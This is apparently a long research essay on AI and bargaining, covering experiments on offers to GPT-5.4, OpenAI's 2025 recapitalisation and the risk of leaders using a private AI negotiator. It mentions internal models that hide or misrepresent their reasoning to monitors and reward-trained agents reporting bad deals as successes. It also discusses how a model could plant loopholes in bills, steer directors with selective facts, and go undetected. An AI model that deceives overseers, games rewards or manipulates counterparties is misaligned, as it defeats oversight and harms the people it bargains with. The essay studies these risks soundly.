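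Much of this difference is probably due to who benefited. In the Osaka study, the person who stood to gain was another student who had not chosen to use an AI. In the other two studies, the AI bargained for a player who had supposedly delegated the task to it. People may feel protective of a bystander, but less so of an opponent who sends an AI. An investor negotiating with a company's AI agent faces such an opponent, so the sympathy in the Osaka results is a poor guide to how the investor would behave.

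Unlike Fu and colleagues, Erlei and colleagues let people choose their opponent. Their 480 participants included responders who could bargain with a person, a person with an AI adviser, or an autonomous AI. Most preferred a person, and responders demanded more money to reach a deal with the autonomous AI. The researchers also paid participants to predict how each opponent would behave. Responders whose predictions implied they would earn most from the AI overwhelmingly chose another opponent.

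This avoidance was a mistake by the responders' own estimates. A responder who expects $5 from the AI and $4 from a person gives up an expected dollar by choosing the person, and the AI's owner loses a deal. Such avoidance would be less common where few alternative partners exist. The result is also from 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, whereas 86% of the Osaka students said they used ChatGPT regularly. Familiarity may have weakened the aversion since then, although Godazgar and colleagues still found a penalty in 2026.

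Some people defer to an algorithm. Fu and colleagues describe experiments by Shen and Jin (2024) in which people imagined negotiating a purchase. They made counteroffers closer to the asking price when an algorithm had set it, because they thought its prices were more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds. If a seller's algorithm asks $1,000 for a sofa, a buyer might offer $950, when he would have offered a human salesman $850.

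People can defer to an AI in one setting and make it low offers in another because they know different things in each. In the Osaka game everyone knew that there were 100 points to divide, so GPT-5.4 had no extra information for people to defer to. A shopper doesn't know what a sofa is worth to the seller, so they might treat an AI's price as evidence. Fu and colleagues also summarise a study by Sondern and colleagues (2025), in which people who imagined negotiating a job with an AI expected to trust it less and to feel less satisfied with the outcome. Giving the AI an avatar did not remove the difference. Low trust and deference on price can also go together, since a buyer may doubt a seller's goodwill and still believe its figures. Both studies asked people about imagined deals, so they are weaker evidence of what people would do with their own money.

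### Whether the lower offers were a good adjustment

Offering an AI less than a person could be good bargaining rather than prejudice if the AI accepts less, and the Osaka data can be used to check whether it does. Fu and colleagues separately ran GPT-5.4 through the first stage 100 times for every possible offer, using the same prompt. When it refused an offer, it usually asked for 40 points and offered the first player 60, worth 36 to her after the delay. The table shows her expected payoff from each offer, calculated from these results and assuming that she accepts the 60.

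| First offer to GPT-5.4 | Chance that it accepts | Expected points for the first player |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |
| 42 | nearly 100% | about 58 |

The best offer to the AI is somewhere between 34 and 38 points, so the students' average of 38.2 was close to ideal. They would have earned about three points less per round if they had offered the AI as much as they offered one another.

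It is less clear that the students worked this out. They earned an average of 56.3 points, about five fewer than if they had always offered 38, because many offered too little and some offered more than they needed to. As first players, they did earn more against GPT-5.4 than against one another, but mostly because 11 of the 130 rounds between people ended without a deal, leaving both sides with nothing, while every round that a student opened against GPT-5.4 ended in a deal. Counting only the rounds that ended in a deal, first players earned about 56 points against both kinds of opponent.

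Before playing, the students overestimated how much GPT-5.4 would offer them and how long the talks would take. The offers they predicted from the AI did not differ significantly from those they predicted from people.

Treating the AI as a perfectly rational player would have been a worse mistake. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), people judged AI to be driven by reason and humans by emotion, and they made more economically rational choices in the ultimatum game when they thought their opponent was an AI. A student who reasoned like that in Osaka might have offered GPT-5.4 just over 16 points, which it would almost always have refused. Although GPT-5.4 was told to earn as much as possible, it turned down 24 points in 70% of the trials. It then usually asked for 40 points, which were worth only 16 to it.

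Current models can also be easy to bargain with. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI distribute the pie?*, found that language models making offers in the ultimatum game gave up a large share of the payoff, and an even larger share when the responder was human. People who have learned this from public chatbots could expect the same from a private AI that its owner has trained to concede less. The Osaka students knew the name of the model they faced, but a name would help little if nobody outside the company had used the model.

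### What knowing would have to change

These experiments leave out most of what a more skilled negotiator would exploit. The Osaka students and the groups of three knew exactly how much there was to divide, and nobody could argue or make claims. An AI had no reservation price to infer and no opportunity to bluff.

Offering less would be a weak defence against those skills. In the house sale, where the surplus is $100,000, a buyer who knows that an AI is bargaining for the seller and offers 3.5% less of the surplus, as the Osaka students did, would save $3,500. A successful bluff about a $480,000 rival bid would cost him $40,000. Knowing that he faces an AI would help him far more if it led him to ask for proof of the bid.

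People may also become more suspicious of what a machine tells them, as the Diplomacy players seem to have been with Cicero, though suspicion can make them refuse good offers. In Project Deal, knowing that AI agents were doing all the trading did not clearly help people with weaker agents notice their disadvantage.

On this evidence, people are less generous when they know the other side is an AI, and sometimes they gain a few points by it. None of the experiments found people adjusting to how skilled the AI was. In the one by Godazgar and colleagues, people kept making lower offers for ten rounds when there was nothing to adjust to. To test whether people adjust to skill, an experiment would have to vary the AI's strength, give it private information and let it talk, then measure whether people who know its strength check its claims more carefully or get better terms.

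## OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation: what set the terms

Unlike in the bargaining experiments, nobody in a deal worth billions knows exactly how much there is to divide, and an outsider may be able to forbid the deal. Both were true of OpenAI's recapitalisation, which changed who owned what in the company. The talks lasted about a year, ended in October 2025, and involved investors, OpenAI's partner Microsoft, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent. Nothing in the parties' accounts suggests that an AI conducted any of the talks.

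### What each side wanted and could block

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns and answered to the non-profit's board. OpenAI later decided that it needed a more conventional corporate structure to raise tens of billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI struggles to price Microsoft stake in deal to become for-profit company* (2025). Its first plan would have turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The non-profit would have given up control of the business in return for a stake in it.

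Investors could not forbid or compel the recapitalisation, but they could make their money depend on it. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors in the October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not changed its structure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, set a tighter deadline in March 2025. According to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank would arrange up to $40 billion, with the first $10 billion due in April. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed the recapitalisation by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances, and $10 billion if it did not. Missing the deadline would therefore have reduced the investment by up to $20 billion.

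Microsoft could refuse to change its existing contract, which gave it a share of OpenAI's revenue and ran until the end of 2030. Getting Microsoft's approval was one of the main obstacles, according to CNBC-TV18's *OpenAI restructure to give nonprofit over $100 billion stake* (2025). Microsoft could demand only so much, because too large a stake could attract competition regulators.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to the whole deal. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a Delaware non-profit is meant to benefit, and California's supervises charitable assets held in the state. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024. She wanted the mission to take priority over profit, and she wanted the non-profit to keep control and be paid fairly for anything it gave up.

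The non-profit's board had to approve the deal, and its duty was to the mission. But its members included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose own shareholding in the new company was still under discussion. A former employee told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the board had an obvious conflict of interest and would want to pay the non-profit as little cash as it could justify. In practice, the attorneys general did much of the non-profit's bargaining.

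### The terms and what set them

The parties published the result but not the offers that led to it, so the last two columns of the table are judgements based on the public record.

| Term | What mainly set it | What a better negotiator might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit appoints and removes the company's directors | Attorneys general's power to object | Little |
| Non-profit's safety committee can halt a release | Attorneys general's power to object | The wording |
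| Non-profit gets about 26% of the company, and more if its value rises enough | Attorneys general's review, a rival bid and uncertain forecasts | A lot, since each point was worth $5 billion |
| Microsoft gets about 27% | Its right to refuse, its past investment and competition law | Some |
| Microsoft's licence runs to 2032, and OpenAI orders $250 billion of its cloud services | Trading across issues | A lot |
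| Up to $20 billion of funding depends on the deadline | SoftBank's freedom to invest less | Some, but only before signing |

### Control and safety

OpenAI gave up its first plan under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits their "engagement and prompting", and SiliconANGLE (2025) also reports that their scrutiny led OpenAI's executives to drop the plan. In May 2025, Altman announced a new version in which the non-profit would keep control.

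The attorneys general held the stronger position because, like the patient side in Rubinstein's model, they lost little by delay. OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion at the end of the year, as SoftBank had publicly disclosed in March. The deadline put less pressure on Microsoft, which could accept its old contract, although as a large backer it would also have lost if OpenAI ran short of money.

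Arguments also affected the terms, but outsiders can't measure how much. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May, OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on serious misconceptions. Such arguments would have had little influence on OpenAI if Bonta had lacked the power to act on them.

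A more skilful negotiator for OpenAI probably couldn't have removed the demand that the non-profit keep control, but it might have recognised the demand sooner. OpenAI's first plan lasted from September 2024 until the following May. If the attorneys general were never going to accept it, pursuing it used up much of the time before SoftBank's deadline. Skill at working out early what the other side will refuse would have saved OpenAI time more than money.

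Skill could also have made a difference in the drafting. The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI lists six kinds of decision that need the non-profit's written approval, including changing the mission, selling major assets and giving other shares a vote on directors. The non-profit's safety committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. But the non-profit's powers last only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the board consents to a change of control.

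The promise to stay in California is similarly qualified. Bonta announced it as a commitment in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), but in the memorandum it is subject to the boards' legal duties and the non-profit's ability to pursue its mission. Moving the headquarters requires the same 21 days' notice. OpenAI's lawyers may have won these qualifications, or California may never have expected a firmer promise.

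Critics doubt that the non-profit's formal powers will matter much. One of them, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was illusory because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

### Musk's bid and the price of the non-profit's share

In January 2025, negotiators were discussing a value of about $30 billion for the non-profit's side. In October, the non-profit received shares worth about $130 billion. Most of the difference could have come from better terms or from the company's rising value, depending on what the $30 billion was a share of.

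Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, estimates that $30 billion was between 9% and 19% of OpenAI's value, compared with 26% in the final deal. The final figures imply that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, so a 9% to 19% share would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. The rise in OpenAI's value therefore accounts for $15 billion to $65 billion of the $100 billion increase, and the larger share accounts for the remaining $35 billion to $85 billion.

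Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, complicated the talks in February 2025 when he and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion in cash for OpenAI's operating assets, with a deadline of 10 May (Mathews, 2025, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI*). OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer within days. Musk said he would drop it if OpenAI stopped converting into a for-profit (Botros, 2025, *Elon Musk says he’ll withdraw his $97 billion bid*).

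OpenAI's board did not intend to sell, unlike the house seller with a rival bid. Fortune (2025) noted that a non-profit board, unlike a company's, has no duty to accept the highest price. On Binmore and colleagues' account, the bid should therefore have had no effect as an outside option.

The bid could still affect the price as evidence of what the non-profit's assets were worth. Jennings had to judge whether the non-profit was getting fair value, and $30 billion would have been hard to defend after someone had publicly offered three times as much. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in *OpenAI is not for sale* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025), said the board was entitled to refuse the bid but could not ignore what it implied about the value of the non-profit's assets. A larger stake for the non-profit would leave less for OpenAI's other shareholders.

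In September 2025, OpenAI announced that the non-profit's stake would exceed $100 billion, slightly more than Musk's figure. His figure may have influenced the size of the stake, but the company's rising value could have produced a similar number without him, since 19% of $500 billion is $95 billion.

Musk had also sued to stop the restructuring, but the deal closed anyway. In May 2026 a jury found that he had filed too late, according to AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), and he said he would appeal.

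Private information probably mattered most for this term. The old structure capped investors' returns, and in the recapitalisation the non-profit gave up its claim to profits above the cap. That claim would be worth a great deal if OpenAI became enormously profitable and little otherwise. OpenAI's managers knew more than any regulator about its research and likely revenue, and they and the investors would own more of the company if the non-profit accepted less.

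The attorneys general had two defences against being misled. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal independently. California made its promise not to object conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts and on nothing important having changed since. OpenAI could therefore have lost the approval it wanted if it had misled California about the company's prospects.

The non-profit also receives extra shares if the company reaches a certain valuation, according to *Built to benefit everyone* by OpenAI's chair (Taylor, 2025). A term like this lets two sides with different forecasts agree, because the optimistic side gives up something it expects to be able to afford. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the non-profit's shares were worth about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025. Its rights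 to further shares were worth $26.8 billion, nearly a fifth as much.

A better negotiator on either side could have gained most on the exact size of the nonprofit's stake. The attorneys general would have rejected 10% and investors would have rejected 60%, but nothing public explains why the two sides settled on 26% rather than 24% or 28%. A two-point change in either direction would have shifted $10 billion.

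### Microsoft's trades

Microsoft's agreement contained more issues to trade. OpenAI (2025) gives the main terms:

- Microsoft holds about 27% of the new company, worth about $135 billion. Before OpenAI's recent funding rounds, it held 32.5%.
- Its rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and now cover models developed after AGI.
- If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel must confirm it.
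- Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal, meaning the right to be offered OpenAI's computing contracts before any rival.
- OpenAI will buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

Some of these trades probably created value. A guaranteed order may have been worth more to Microsoft than the chance to match rival suppliers, while OpenAI needed more computing power than it wanted to buy from one company. Less skilled negotiators might have missed that exchange and spent months arguing over the percentage alone.

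Some of Microsoft's rights end when OpenAI reaches AGI, and OpenAI would know first how close it was. If OpenAI could decide alone that it had reached AGI, it could threaten to make that declaration whenever it wanted better terms. Requiring the panel's independent confirmation removed most of that threat, however well OpenAI argued its case.

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment to the agreement that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 regardless of progress towards AGI, but their total would be capped. Microsoft would stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

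Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI had added $100 billion to its contract with Amazon's cloud business, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft and OpenAI Announce Revised Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties* (2026). In January 2025, Microsoft had also given up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in the same week that OpenAI announced a data-centre venture with SoftBank. The timing is consistent with Microsoft's hold on OpenAI weakening each time OpenAI found another supplier. It doesn't prove that the new partners forced Microsoft to make concessions, and Microsoft got something in return in 2026.

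SoftBank's condition had its intended effect, as the recapitalisation closed two months before the deadline. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) reports that SoftBank made its second payment on 26 December. Other investors contributed $11 billion, bringing the total to $41 billion. In March, OpenAI might have negotiated a later deadline or a smaller penalty, which would have strengthened its position against the attorneys general, but it would perhaps have had to accept a lower valuation.

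### What better advisers are worth in mergers

The effect of negotiating skill is easier to study in mergers than in OpenAI's recapitalisation, which can't be rerun with a weaker team. There are thousands of mergers, and the companies involved hire investment banks of varying quality to value the target and help negotiate its price.

*When It Pays to Pay Your Investment Banker* (Golubov, Petmezas and Travlos, 2012) compared American acquirers advised by one of the eight largest merger banks with those advised by smaller ones. It measured each acquirer's share return around the announcement, adjusted for market movements. An acquirer's shares tend to fall if investors think it has overpaid. When the target was a listed company, returns were about one percentage point higher for acquirers with a top-tier bank, a difference worth $65.83 million to an average acquirer. Top-tier banks also charged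 higher fees for these deals.

Golubov and colleagues attribute the gain both to finding combinations that create more value and to winning the acquirer a larger share of it. They found no such advantage when the target was unlisted. They think this is because a takeover of a listed company demands more skill and puts more of the bank's reputation at risk.

Companies don't choose their banks at random, so a simple comparison of returns can mislead. Large acquirers tend to hire top banks and also tend to earn lower returns, which would make those banks look worse than they are. A top bank may also attract better-run clients or turn down weak deals to protect its reputation, which would make it look better. Golubov and colleagues first modelled the choice of bank using the acquirer's past dealings with top-tier banks, then estimated returns with an adjustment for that choice. The adjustment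 assumes that those past dealings affect returns only through the choice of bank, which nobody can fully test.

Earlier work had found little reason to pay for a famous adviser. In *Investment Bank Market Share, Contingent Fee Payments, and the Performance of Acquiring Firms*, Rau (2000) found that banks that completed more deals won more business, but their market share was unrelated to how well their past clients had done. In tender offers, which go directly to the target's shareholders, acquirers did worse afterwards when more of their bank's fee depended on closing. The reward that Bergemann and colleagues used to train their Qwen models had a similar flaw.

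*Do Investment Banks Matter for M&A Returns?* (Bao and Edmans, 2011) estimated a separate effect for each bank, which avoided having to decide which ones were top-tier. Banks at the 75th percentile delivered returns 1.26 percentage points higher than those at the 25th, a large gap when the average return was 0.72%. The differences persisted over time, which suggests skill rather than luck, and they remained after the study allowed for differences between acquirers. But a bank's reputation did not identify the good ones. The study therefore supports Golubov and colleagues' view that advisers matter, but casts doubt on choosing them by size. *The Value of "Boutique" Financial Advisors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Song, Wei and Zhou, 2013) found that acquirers advised by small specialist firms tended to pay lower premiums.

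The other side's adviser also matters. *Financial Advisors and Shareholder Wealth Gains in Corporate Takeovers* (Kale, Kini and Ryan, 2003) found that the acquirer's share of the total gain rose with its bank's reputation relative to that of the target's bank. This fits the results for the executives in *When AI Joins the Table* and suggests that Jennings's decision to hire Moelis reduced any advantage OpenAI had in expertise.

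Good advisers also seem to be worth their fees when companies borrow, but probably because of their reputation rather than their negotiating skill. Fang (2005), in *Investment Bank Reputation and the Price and Quality of Underwriting Services*, adjusted for how companies and banks choose each other and found that companies issuing bonds through reputable banks paid lower interest and higher fees, and still raised more money after fees. The benefit was clearest for risky bonds, where reputable banks were strictest about which issuers they accepted. Investors apparently treat the bank's involvement as a sign that the borrower is sound. A negotiator with the same skill but no record of turning down bad borrowers could not offer investors that reassurance.

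## A private AI negotiator against investors, partners, governments and boards

Every party to OpenAI's recapitalisation could hire bankers and lawyers of roughly the same quality. That balance would end if a few leaders of an AI company had a private AI negotiator, meaning an AI agent or adviser stronger than any the other side could get.

### The worry and the doubts about it

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a broader version of this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials or staff, who can refuse, but advanced AI could do their work instead. Davidson and colleagues warn in particular about a small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI systems, which might be skilled at persuasion and strategy. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose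 About Internal Deployments?*, also list concentration of power and misuse by insiders among the risks of models that companies use internally.

A deal, unlike a coup, needs the other side's agreement, so the worry is that one side keeps getting the better of lawful deals, perhaps without the other noticing. Vaccaro, who ran MIT's negotiation competition, told the Financial Times that strong models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. But she said the gap in bargaining strength could grow if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources (interview relayed in Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*).

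Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, doubt that a more capable system automatically gives its owner more power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, summarises their view as being that institutions, incentives and regulation determine who wields AI and under what constraints. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that their predictions about persuasion and forecasting have already been falsified or soon will be.

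A private AI negotiator could succeed even if the prediction about persuasion were correct. An investor who would accept a valuation of $120 billion and settles at $112 billion still gains from the deal, so the AI doesn't have to persuade it to act against its interests. The point about institutions is harder to answer, because negotiating skill could do little against the attorneys general's power to block OpenAI's first plan.

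### How far ahead the internal models are

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. People at both companies are discussing whether to stop releasing their strongest models and keep them for internal use. Mills cites hundreds of mathematical results as public signs of the gap, all of which unreleased models contributed to. They include an Anthropic mathematician's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

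These examples are weak evidence about bargaining, because a newer model isn't always a better negotiator. There is more direct evidence that stronger models help, but it compares two publicly available models. In September 2026, according to Realtid, 201 Anthropic employees in six offices swapped books through AI agents. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to get everyone a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, with Opus produced a gain of about 0.12, six times as large.

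Companies have so far mostly delayed or restricted their strongest models rather than kept them secret. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, and OpenAI expected to offer the model more widely within weeks. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Even a delay of a few months is long enough to negotiate a financing.

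The gap could also become permanent. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. One predicted that a company would train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it.

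OpenAI already uses its models to support its dealmaking. In a post about its work with the accounting firm PwC, OpenAI reports that its finance team has managed more than 200 investor interactions with a tool called IR-GPT and processed five times as many contracts without adding staff. OpenAI has also given its sales staff an assistant that helps them research customers and prepare for meetings. Another tool turns signed contracts into searchable data (OpenAI, 2025). That data could show a negotiator which terms earlier customers accepted. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Automates Finance With AI Across Treasury, Tax, Reporting*, OpenAI also uses AI in corporate development, the department that handles acquisitions and investments, and in a trial of a purchasing agent.

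These accounts describe preparation and paperwork. None describes an AI bargaining with an investor or mentions the tools running on unreleased models.

The owner of a private AI negotiator might also have trouble trusting it. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them. Models trained by reward also learn to game the reward. An agent rewarded for closing deals might close a bad one and tell its owner it was a success.

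### A $10 billion financing

Suppose a company is raising $10 billion. It would accept a valuation as low as $100 billion before the new money, and the investor would go up to $120 billion. If V is the agreed valuation in billions of dollars, the investor's stake is 10/(V + 10).

| What happens | Valuation | Investor's stake | Gain to existing owners over an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides split the range evenly | $110 billion | 8.33% | – |
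| The company wins a 60% share by skill | $112 billion | 8.20% | $164 million |
| A rival offers $118 billion, and the sides split the rest evenly | $119 billion | 7.75% | $698 million |

The last column assumes the company is worth $120 billion including the new money. On that assumption, the whole range between the two reservation prices is worth about $1.7 billion, because the investor's stake can vary only between 7.69% and 9.09%. The rival offer is worth more than four times as much to the owners as the extra skill. To get $119 billion by skill alone, the company would have to win 95% of the range. On Binmore and colleagues' account, the investor only has to match the rival's $118 billion, and the rival offer is still worth nearly four times as much as the extra skill.

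A gain of $164 million would easily justify using a model the company already has, but it would barely change who controls the company. Five financings with the same gain would give the existing owners less than one extra percentage point of ownership.

The negotiator could gain more by raising the investor's limit. The $120 billion limit is the investor's estimate, and it depends on what the company can sell with its next models. If a persuasive presentation raised it to $130 billion, an even split of the bargaining range would give a valuation of $115 billion and a stake of 8%. That is worth $400 million to the owners, more than twice the gain from winning 60% of the original range.

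Trading one term for another could be worth still more. Suppose the investor sees a 20% chance that the company will end up selling for only $40 billion, while the founders see a 5% chance. In such a sale, the investor's 8.2% stake would bring in $3.3 billion, but a contract that repaid the investor first would return its full $10 billion. The investor would value this protection at 20% of the $6.7 billion difference, or about $1.3 billion, while the founders would expect it to cost them about $0.3 billion. Offering it in return for a higher valuation would create about $1 billion of value by the two sides' own estimates, six times what the founders gain by winning 60% of the range.

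The trade can also give the investor evidence of the founders' confidence. Founders who privately feared a 20% chance of a bad sale would want a much higher price for the protection, so offering it at a low price suggests that they are confident. Skilled human lawyers already make trades like this one, so a private AI negotiator would have to find better ones that they miss.

### Four kinds of counterparty

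Financing is only one kind of deal, so the table lists what would help or hinder a private AI negotiator against each party its owners might bargain with.

| | Investors | Partners | Governments | The company's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company knows and they don't | Forecasts, unreleased models, other offers | Its future need for computing, other suppliers | What its unreleased models can do | Whatever management leaves out |
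| Terms to settle | Price, board seats, vetoes, protection | Price, volume, exclusivity, licences over years | A few main duties and a lot of wording | Pay, shares, delegated powers, releases |
| What they can check | Accounts, contracts, customers | Deliveries and payments | Models and documents, if the law allows | Company records, if directors know to ask |
| Who advises them | Banks, lawyers, analysts | In-house teams | Officials, outside experts, hired banks | Often advisers whom management suggested |
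| Whether they meet again | At the next financing | Constantly | Constantly | Several times a year |

Investors can audit last year's revenue but not an unfinished model. The company's next fundraising gives them some protection, because investors who paid for an exaggerated forecast will be harder to convince again. That protection is weaker if the company plans to raise money only once more. A stock market listing also helps, because buyers can see a market price and have less to bargain over. Mills notes that Anthropic is now listed.

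Partnerships offer the most terms to trade, and so the most chances to create shared value. An AI company's largest partners, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, have their own AI teams, so a private negotiator would have less of an advantage over them. Smaller customers have no such team, but they can go elsewhere. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic was taking a hard line on discounts once customers had used up what they had bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. A negotiator that pushed those customers harder would give them more reason to switch.

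Governments have the most leverage. In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a Trump directive barring foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien describes the government's action as an effective ban, and one of the models returned two weeks later on the government's terms. Negotiating skill would have been little use against that kind of power.

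Skill could matter a lot in drafting rules, however. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that current rules blur the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", so a company can run a working system internally and escape the obligations. One loose definition could be worth more to a company than a concession on the main duty. A strong model could check every draft of a bill for such loopholes and propose innocent-looking wording that creates them. Officials would need similar help to spot them, and a public model might well be good enough, since finding a loophole is easier than winning an argument about one.

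A board is supposed to be on the same side as the chief executive, but the two bargain over the chief executive's pay and shares and over which decisions need the board's approval. Directors are mostly part-time and rely on papers that management writes. An AI adviser could help a chief executive influence directors without making a false statement that someone could catch, by choosing which true facts to put in those papers, in what order, and how close to the vote to present them.

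The private AI negotiator would probably have its largest edge against the board, and the gain would be control more than money. But the board also has the simplest remedies. It can demand access to the same model, hire its own advisers or dismiss the chief executive, so the edge would last only until directors suspect that they need to act. Among outsiders, the negotiator would have the largest edge over an investor bidding alone, against a deadline, for a company whose value depends on unreleased models, and the smallest over a regulator who can forbid the deal and is in no hurry.

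### Whether the other side would notice

An AI agent that writes its own messages is the easiest kind to detect because it replies within seconds at any hour and keeps track of every earlier offer. Diplomacy players who knew to look for a machine got better at spotting it.

The law is also strictest in this case. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. A company that builds an agent for its own use in the EU counts as a provider. According to Realtid, Anthropic is considering a further safeguard in which users would sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. If the other side could see the document, it would know that an AI was bargaining.

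That duty does not cover an AI adviser behind a human negotiator, because the adviser interacts only with its own user. Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in the text their systems generate, with an exception for systems that help with ordinary editing. Those marks are lost when a negotiator reads a suggestion and says it in her own words.

Large deals also leave more time for advice than the experiments did. Lawyers exchange drafts over weeks, so a person can ask the model about every clause before replying. In these deals, an AI that only advises can contribute almost as much as one that negotiates directly, with much less risk of being discovered.

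Using the model only to prepare leaves no trace in the talks. The model estimates the other side's limits, ranks its priorities and rehearses the arguments, and then a person negotiates without it. This gives up the model's live persuasion and its ability to respond to surprises but keeps most of the planning, which was Cicero's main strength. OpenAI's staff already prepare in a similar way with public tools, so even if they told an investor "we used AI to prepare," the investor would learn little about how strong the model was.

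One company makes too few large deals for the other side to infer its negotiator's strength from the results. Suppose a company normally gets half the surplus, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points from deal to deal, and a private AI negotiator raises its average to 60%. An observer would need about 18 deals for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The observer would also have to know the surplus in each deal, which outsiders almost never do.

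Existing rules about internal models would not fill the gap. Charnock and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, and that the EU's code of practice asks for a description of how a model has been used. Neither specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose. Both address large-scale dangers rather than fairness to an investor.

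Charnock and colleagues propose that companies should also disclose what tasks their internal models do, roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are, and how the models score on persuasion tests. Those facts would be useful to a counterparty. But the proposal covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research and maintaining key infrastructure, so a model used only for negotiating would not be covered. The most sensitive details would go to regulators and auditors, not to investors.

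Leaks are a more likely source of information. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills about the models inside two companies, which suggests that investors could at least learn that a stronger model exists. They would find it much harder to learn that the chief executive used it to prepare for a particular meeting.

### What a claim is worth to a suspicious investor

An investor who suspects that a company is using a private AI negotiator can give the company's claims less weight without proving the suspicion. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it.

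Suppose the investor in the $10 billion financing thinks there is a 50% chance that the company has a rival offer of $118 billion. The company says it has one. By Bayes' rule, the investor's new belief is

(0.5 × chance of the claim if true) / (0.5 × chance of the claim if true + 0.5 × chance of the claim if false)

If the company would make the claim whether or not it had the offer, both chances are 1 and the belief stays at 50%. If a company without an offer would bluff only one time in five, the belief rises to 83%.

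Whether the investor puts the chance that the rival is real at 50% or 83% can decide the price. Suppose the investor can make one last bid and believes the company is worth $130 billion including the new money. It gains $156 million if it matches the claimed rival offer of $118 billion and $833 million if it gets the deal at $110 billion, but the low bid loses the deal if the rival is real. At 50%, the low bid is worth $417 million on average, so the investor ignores the claim. At 83%, the low bid is worth only $139 million, and the investor matches. The investor switches at 81%, so the claim works only if the investor thinks the company would bluff less than about 23% of the time when it has no rival.

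A better bluffer could therefore end up with less influence. People who bluff sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, so a person's confidence is some evidence that a claim is true. An AI that never slips would make true and false claims sound alike, and an investor who understood this would give both less weight. This would also hurt honest companies, because mentioning a real offer would no longer be enough to convince the investor.

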